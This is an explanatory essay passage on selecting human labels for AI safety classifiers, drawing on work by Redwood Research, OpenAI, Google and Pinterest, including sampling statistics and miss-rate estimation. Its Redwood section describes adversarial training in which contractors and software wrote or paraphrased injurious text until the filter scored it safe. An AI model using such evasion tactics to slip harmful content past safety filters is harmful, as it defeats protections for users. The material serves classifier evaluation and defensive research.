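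Uncertainty sampling beat random sampling on the news task, with an F1 of 0.69 compared with 0.52, but did worse on hate speech, with 0.05 compared with 0.13. BALD and BADGE, which are meant to correct weaknesses of plain uncertainty sampling, also scored below random sampling on hate speech, at 0.08 and 0.09. The best rule on that task scored only 0.19. Silcock and Löwe tested each rule for significance only against the best one, so they did not directly test the gap between uncertainty and random sampling.

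Rarity alone can't explain the difference, because the targets were about equally rare in the two tasks. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the difference depends on how well the classifier already recognises its target. In a version of the news task where world and sports news were both targets, 50 to 60 percent of the unlabelled articles that the classifier picked out were in fact world or sports news. On hate speech, the share was around 10 percent. If scores near 0.5 mostly reflect a poor classifier's confusion, choosing texts by those scores helps little. Two datasets are too few to confirm this explanation, but it fits the results of Kirk and colleagues, whose classifiers recognised abuse well after a few hundred labels.

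Uncertainty sampling can train a poor hate speech classifier even when it finds many positive examples. In a second version of the task, the 50 starting examples contained only hate speech against Muslims. Uncertainty sampling found 69 more examples of hate speech in its 1,000 labels, while random sampling would be expected to find about 13. It still trained a worse classifier, with an F1 of 0.06 compared with 0.13 for random sampling. Most of the 69 were also aimed at Muslims, and the final classifier detected only 2 percent of hate speech against other religious groups, compared with 17 percent with random sampling. The classifier had scored most hate speech against those groups well below 0.5, so uncertainty sampling seldom selected it for labelling.

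Discriminative active learning did best on those other groups. It does not use the classifier's scores. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones and picks the texts that look least like those already labelled. It found 101 examples of hate speech, 94 of them against other groups, and the final classifier recognised 55 percent of such comments. On the news task with world and sports news as targets, where ordinary scores were already useful, it found only 83 target articles, compared with 219 for uncertainty sampling, and reached an F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.73 for uncertainty sampling.

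## Labels from the wider distribution: rare harms, confident mistakes and measurement

An accepted output is more likely to be unsafe if its score is close to the decision threshold, but most misses may still score far below it, because most outputs do. Suppose a system with t = 0.01 accepts 1,000,000 outputs. Of these, 10,000 score just under the threshold, and 0.8 percent of them are unsafe, which gives 80 misses. The other 990,000 score far below it, and 0.01 percent of them are unsafe, which gives 99 misses.

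People labelling in the band find a miss about every 125 labels, compared with every 10,000 labels further down. A developer who can label only 1,000 outputs can expect to find the most misses by choosing them all from the band. But even if people labelled the whole band and retraining corrected every error in it, the system would still accept 99 of the original 179 unsafe outputs.

The split depends on the rate of harm far below the threshold, which is hard to estimate. If that rate were 0.001 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the 990,000 outputs would contain about 10 misses, and the band would hold nearly nine-tenths of all misses. A developer would need to label tens of thousands of randomly chosen outputs to tell these two rates apart.

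### Confident mistakes

The 99 misses are confident mistakes, which the classifier scores as almost certainly safe. Neither threshold-region sampling nor uncertainty sampling selects them, because both rules use the classifier's uncertainty to find its errors, and its uncertainty about these outputs is very low.

A well-calibrated classifier can still make confident mistakes. If the 990,000 outputs have an average score of 0.0001, a calibrated classifier predicts 99 unsafe outputs among them. The average can also hide a kind of output that the classifier has not learned to recognise. Suppose 198 of the 990,000 describe an injury through an unfamiliar idiom, 99 of those are unsafe, and all the other outputs are safe. The average score is correct, but the true risk for the 198 is 50 percent. Labelling a few of them might teach the classifier the idiom, but they are hard to find. A random sample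 of 1,000 outputs from the 990,000 has only an 18 percent chance of including even one.

Some of these mistakes may occur because the classifier does not understand the text. *Redwood Research's current project* gives the example of priests who aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the story then says only that they were successful. Some of Redwood's classifiers accepted the passage. When Shlegeris had language models continue it, the smaller ones wrote as though nothing bad had happened to Fil, while the largest version of GPT-3 understood. He decided not to count a classifier's miss as a failure if the generator also failed to understand that somebody was hurt. More labels might not fix this kind of mistake in a small classifier, but a larger model could flag it.

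### The no-free-lunch argument

One objection to using a larger model to find mistakes is what Shlegeris calls a no-free-lunch theorem, though he argues for it informally. If a developer has some way, other than closeness to the threshold, to pick out outputs that the classifier has probably got wrong, the deployed system could apply the same check to every output and use the result in deciding whether to accept it. For instance, if a second model gets some outputs right that the classifier gets wrong, the system could combine the two models' scores.

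In the example, suppose a second model flags 1,000 of the 990,000 outputs, and 5 percent of those are unsafe. People labelling them would find one miss per 20 labels, six times as often as in the band near the threshold. But the system could reject all 1,000 instead. That would prevent 50 misses and add 950 false rejections, which is worthwhile for an operator who treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false rejection. Nobody would need to label the flagged outputs, except perhaps a few dozen to confirm the 5 percent rate.

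The argument implies a limit on how often any search can succeed, though Shlegeris does not state it this way. If the operator fully uses every available signal, the developer cannot identify in advance any group of accepted outputs with a risk above t, because the system would already reject that group. With t = 0.01, a search therefore needs at least 100 labels per miss on average. Labelling just under the threshold comes close to that limit, which is why Shlegeris exempts it from the argument.

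A signal that is too weak to change a decision can still be useful for choosing which outputs to label. Suppose the second model's alarms have a 0.5 percent chance of being right. The system should still accept those outputs, because their risk is below t. But people who label them will find an average of one miss per 200 labels, fifty times as often as if they chose at random among outputs with such low scores. This finds misses nearly as often as labeling near the threshold does, and it finds different ones.

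Shlegeris cautions that an ensemble may be too slow or expensive to run on every output, but a developer can easily run it on a sample and send the disagreements to labellers. He still thinks the core of the problem is probably solved if the only remaining step is distillation, which trains a single model to reproduce the ensemble's scores and needs no human labels. The developer does need people to label the mistakes that the single model and the ensemble share, but has no signal left for finding them.

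Users can report an output only after seeing it, so their reports can guide labelling but cannot change the decision to show that output. Reports are also an incomplete guide. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. They point out that people under-report many harms and do not report content they were looking for, and they found only a weak correlation between their estimates and confirmed reports.

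People who write unsafe text until the classifier accepts it are another exception. They find a definite classifier mistake, but their method produces new text, so the system couldn't use it to test incoming outputs.

### OpenAI's mixture of sampling rules

OpenAI ran its three rules (random sampling, uncertainty sampling and sampling above a score cut-off) in parallel. The random samples kept some of the training data in line with production traffic. OpenAI then pooled the selections, grouped samples that shared certain metadata, and weighted each group by the square root of its size. A group with 100 times as many samples as another therefore had only ten times the weight, which made the batch more varied.

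Markov and colleagues compared this mixture with random sampling alone. The last two columns of the table show some of their percentages as expected counts in a batch of 2,000 labels.

| Category | Random sampling | Mixture | Found in 2,000 random labels | Found in 2,000 mixture labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.6 | 13 |
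| Any undesired category | 3.4% | 40% | 69 | 809 |

Random sampling would be expected to find about two hateful threats across the experiment's three rounds, too few to train on. After those rounds, the classifier trained on the mixture was better at ranking undesired texts above harmless ones in all eight categories. The improvement was largest for rare harms, at up to tenfold.

This is strong evidence against relying on random labels alone when harm is rare, but it doesn't show which part of the mixture helped most. The cut-off rule might have supplied most of the undesired texts and most of the improvement, or the texts near 0.5 might have mattered more. Markov and colleagues leave a comparison of strategies to future work. Their experiment also provides little evidence about confident mistakes, because only the random part of the mixture could have included unsafe texts with very low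 scores, and at these rates it would rarely have done so.

After several rounds with the full mixture, a few subcategories still had very few undesired examples, so OpenAI had a language model write similar ones and people labelled the results. Markov and colleagues report a clear improvement from adding them.

OpenAI also looked for confident errors without using the sampling rules. One method deleted words from a training example, as long as the score stayed high, to see which words the classifier was relying on. About 97 percent of the words it isolated seemed unsafe, but the rest included punctuation and long fragments that the classifier had apparently memorised. Staff also searched by hand for inputs that each new version misclassified. Early versions confidently scored as hateful some phrases that only named a group of people. These were false rejections rather than misses, but uncertainty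 sampling would have overlooked them too, because their scores were far from 0.5.

This probably happened because such phrases appeared mostly in hateful training examples. OpenAI built 69,000 examples from templates that attached the same negative descriptions to groups of people and to ordinary objects, so the classifier had to learn to consider the description and its target together. The average score for detecting hateful content, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.417 to 0.551. Drawing more texts from production would probably have been a slow way to get the same contrast.

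### Redwood's written attacks

Redwood went further in creating examples instead of sampling them. For its initial training set, it used simple word rules to choose prompts likely to lead to injuries. One rule matched "sliced" near a mention of a weapon but not near any mention of food.

Redwood added examples in three rounds of adversarial training, in which people or software look for examples the classifier gets wrong and the developer trains on them. First, contractors wrote injurious passages by hand and could submit one if the classifier scored it below 0.05. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and Redwood kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. Finally, contractors rewrote passages with software that suggested edits. People labelled the examples from all three rounds.

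| Source of the examples | Training examples | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Completions of injury-prone prompts | 166,210 | 10% |
| Passages written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Accepted paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Passages rewritten with software | 4,904 | 62% |

The limit of 0.05 was much looser than the final thresholds of around 0.0018. Redwood chose it to get more examples, accepting the risk that they might be less like the failures that mattered. The limit works like a very wide one-sided band, so passages scored 0.0001 and 0.04 both qualify. Unlike a sampling rule, this method can produce many confident mistakes, because people write them deliberately.

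To compare data sources fairly, Ziegler and colleagues trained every classifier on 166,210 examples. They removed ordinary examples at random to make room for the attacks, which made up about 11 percent of the final training set. After this training, the average time contractors needed to find a new attack roughly doubled, from 20 to 44 minutes without the software and from 13 to 26 minutes with it.

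Training on labelled attacks made no detectable difference on ordinary prompts. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that filtering with the original classifier, which had seen no attacks, reduced the share of injurious completions from 2.4 percent to about 0.003 percent (confidence interval 0 to 0.007 percent). They estimated that the final classifier reduced it to about 0.002 percent (0 to 0.0056 percent). Nearly all of the improvement on ordinary prompts therefore came from the initial data and a strict threshold.

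The final classifier's two misses on the test set were also hard to judge. In one, somebody tells a man he didn't look good the last time they met, which could mean he had been hurt, ill or drunk. In the other, a remark about a character's past life implies somebody once died. The original classifier missed both the past-life remark and a clearer mention of a character's death. When so few misses remain, the measured rate depends partly on how labellers judge ambiguous cases.

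The team later judged that the project fell well short of its aim and that its first public account had been too positive. After finishing the paper, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting software and produced a completion describing a graphic death. The classifier scored it at 0.10 percent, below the threshold, so a blatant, confident mistake remained after all three rounds.

Redwood's researchers gave several possible reasons. Most of the contractors' attacks were borderline, because the contractors aimed for a low score rather than an obvious injury. People had labelled most of a held-out set of rewritten passages injurious, but with the threshold at 0.5 the classifier called more than 99 percent of the set safe, so it had barely learned from this kind of example. The researchers had also updated the classifier only once during the last round of attacks, which let contractors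 repeat simple tactics that had already worked. They suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot the style of the attacks. These explanations are informed guesses, but they are reasons to ask for more blatant failures and to retrain more often.

### Measuring the miss rate

Labels that are excellent for training can be useless for measuring how often the system fails. Estimating the miss rate, like importance weighting, requires that every accepted output had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Written attacks don't meet this requirement because they weren't sampled from the traffic. Labels taken only from a band near t don't meet it either, because accepted outputs outside the band had no chance of selection.

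Stratified sampling meets the requirement while still favouring the threshold. The developer divides the accepted outputs into groups by score, draws a random sample from each, and scales each sample up to the size of its group. If a group contains N outputs, and people label n of them and find m misses, the group contributes N × m/n misses to the total:

miss rate = (N₁ × m₁/n₁ + N₂ × m₂/n₂) / (N₁ + N₂).

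Suppose people label 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs in the band and find 8 misses, then label 10,000 of the other 990,000 and find 1. The estimate is 10,000 × 8/1,000 + 990,000 × 1/10,000, or 80 + 99 = 179 misses per million accepted outputs, a rate of 0.018 percent. Dividing the 9 misses by the 11,000 labels would give 0.082 percent, more than four times too high. Counting only the band would give 80 misses, less than half the estimated total.

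The table compares different ways of dividing 11,000 labels in this example. The last column gives the standard error, which is roughly how far a typical estimate would be from the true figure of 179.

| Rule for choosing labels | Labels in the band | Labels far below it | Misses found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 110 | 10,890 | 2 | 130 |
| Stratified, as above | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9 | 100 |
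| Chance in proportion to true risk | 4,900 | 6,100 | 40 | 130 |

The stratified division gives close to the most precise estimate of misses possible. For rare harms, the estimate is most precise when each output's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its risk. An output in the band has 80 times the risk of one far below it, so it should be about nine times as likely to be selected. Making it 80 times as likely finds many more misses, but the estimate is no more precise than with random sampling because too few labels are left for the other 990,000 outputs. A developer who wants to measure misses should therefore put only about a twelfth of the labels in the band, although putting all of them there is best for finding misses.

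Stratification saves a modest number of labels here. Random sampling would need about 16,900 labels to be as precise as 11,000 stratified ones, and both estimates are still rough. The stratified estimate is unbiased, so Ziegler and colleagues are too pessimistic, taken literally, when they suggest that there is probably no unbiased way to estimate a very low failure rate except simple random sampling. In practice they are nearly right if most misses are far below the threshold, where the score gives little help in finding them.

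A random sample that contains no misses gives an upper limit on the miss rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of finding no misses in n labels is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 3/n. With no misses in 3,000 random labels, the developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. In the example, where the true rate is 0.018 percent, 3,000 random labels would contain no misses 58 percent of the time. Showing that a rate is below 0.003 percent, the figure Redwood estimated, would take about 100,000 random labels with no misses.

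#### Systems that draw again

Estimates for a system that resamples need a further correction. Suppose Redwood's classifier accepts every completion of one prompt but only a tenth of the completions of another. A test set with 100 completions of each prompt contains 100 accepted completions of the easy prompt and 10 of the hard one. But the deployed system resamples until the classifier accepts a completion for each prompt, so it releases the same number for both. If the classifier also makes more mistakes on hard prompts, the share of misses among accepted completions is lower in the test set than in deployment.

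Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each prompt by one divided by its acceptance rate, which they estimated from 100 new completions. In the example, every accepted completion of the hard prompt counts ten times. The weights ranged from 1 to 100, so one miss on a very hard prompt could change the result a lot. They warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because a few misses with large weights may not have appeared in the test set.

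#### Measurement on platforms

Large platforms use similar methods on content that users have seen. Meta samples views more heavily from parts of its service where violations are more common, and reports a range, such as 18 to 20 violating views in every 10,000. It notes that measuring violations people rarely see requires very large samples.

Pinterest draws a new sample every day. An item's weight in the draw is its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant is added to the score so that every item can be drawn, and an item without a score gets the median score. Dobi and colleagues then apply importance weights, which remove the effect of the risk scores on the average estimate. If the safety models get worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

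Dobi and colleagues advise making sampling depend on risk scores as little as possible while still finding enough violations. In their simulations, raising the score to a power between 0.5 (the square-root rule) and 2 worked reasonably well, and higher powers quickly made the estimates worse. Pinterest uses a power of 1, which loses some precision if the scores are accurate but provides more violations to examine, as in the last row of the table.

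Mistakes by labellers can easily outweigh these gains. If labellers recognise a fraction r of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag a fraction f of safe ones, a true rate θ appears as

r × θ + f × (1 − θ).

When θ and f are both 0.1 percent, about half of the outputs that labellers flag are safe. In the example, where the true rate is 0.018 percent, wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of safe outputs would raise the measured rate to 0.118 percent, more than six times the true rate. Missing a tenth of the unsafe outputs would lower the measured rate by only a tenth. A developer who knows r and f can solve the formula for θ, but when so few outputs are flagged, it is simpler to read each of them a second time.

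### Human labels when models label the rest

Developers now often use a large language model to label most of their data and save people for selected cases. In August 2025, two members of Google's advertising team described one way of choosing those cases. The system of Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, trains classifiers to recognise unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait. Each round works as follows:

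1. A language model labels a very large set of advertisements as clickbait or harmless.
2. The system groups similar advertisements within each label and looks for places where the two sets of groups overlap.
3. In each overlap, it finds pairs of advertisements that are very similar but have opposite labels.
4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, the system favours pairs that cover more of the data.
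5. Half of the expert labels, roughly, go to retraining the model and the rest to testing it.

Krause and Chang compared this method with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They used two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model on an easier and a harder task, and measured each model's agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa.

| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
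|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved a lot with a few hundred times fewer labels. The smaller model did no better than before, though it needed far fewer labels. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang publish no detailed results.

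The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right advertisements, because the expert and crowd labels differed in other ways. The experts agreed with one another much more than the crowd workers agreed with them, and about 40 percent of the expert-labelled examples were violations, compared with about 5 percent of the crowd-labelled ones. A few hundred expert labels on randomly chosen advertisements, or on a random set with the same share of violations, would have been a more informative comparison. The test examples also came from the same selected pairs, so the results measure agreement on confusing cases, not how many bad advertisements would get through in production.

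The method resembles uncertainty sampling because it looks for places where the model's classification changes. But it compares texts instead of scores, so it can catch some confident mistakes. If the model confidently classifies one advertisement as harmless and a nearly identical one as clickbait, experts will see both. The method misses the mistake if the model classifies every advertisement of that kind as harmless, because the model then gives no pair opposite labels.

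*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes another Google system, which looks for advertisements that become offensive beside a particular search. An adult-themed mask may be acceptable when somebody searches for one, but not as a result for "halloween costumes". The system starts from advertisements that people have labelled offensive, finds others with similar images or landing pages, and uses them to select borderline examples. People labelled several thousand of these examples to train a large "teacher" model. The teacher then labelled millions more to train a small, fast "student" model, which Google deploys.

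This is the distillation Shlegeris had in mind. The teacher is too slow to check around 100 billion pairs of searches and advertisements a day, so the deployed system learns from the teacher's labels. The human labels are useful mainly for correcting the teacher.

Google drew examples from both advertisements that users had seen and ones that existing filters had rejected. Kumar and colleagues argue that a model trained only on what users saw would not learn about the offensive material that the filters were already catching. This is a practical reason to include rejected outputs in training.

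Experts also reread examples that were probably mislabelled, including ones that people had called offensive but an early model had confidently scored as harmless. Rereading these examples shows whether the label is wrong or the model made a confident mistake. OpenAI ran a similar check in 2022 by training a model on each half of its data and using each model to score the other half. Staff audited some of the examples where the model and label disagreed, and if more than 30 percent of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed examples. But these checks can find mistakes only on outputs already labelled.

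At Pinterest, a language model labels the daily sample about 15 times faster than human reviewers and at less than a tenth of the cost. Experts first check the model against a set they labelled themselves. Afterwards, people review a smaller sample drawn with the same known probabilities, so the estimated error rates apply to what users see. If the measured rate suddenly rises, experts reread the flagged items that affect it most. Dobi and colleagues found that the wrongly flagged items were usually borderline cases under the rules.

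None of these three reports describes choosing examples for human labeling by how close their scores are to a strict deployment threshold. Google's methods use similarity to find confusing or borderline cases, while Pinterest uses human checks for measurement.

Google also used a separate Gemini model to judge the results of its live test. According to that model, the student reduced the offensive pairs that users saw by more than 80 percent without increasing false rejections. Kumar and colleagues gave the evaluating model a different architecture from the teacher's so that the two would be less likely to share blind spots. It did well when they checked it against experts on difficult borderline examples, but such examples reveal little about confident mistakes. If both the teacher and the evaluating model classify some kind of offensive pair as harmless, the 80 percent figure doesn't count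 those pairs.
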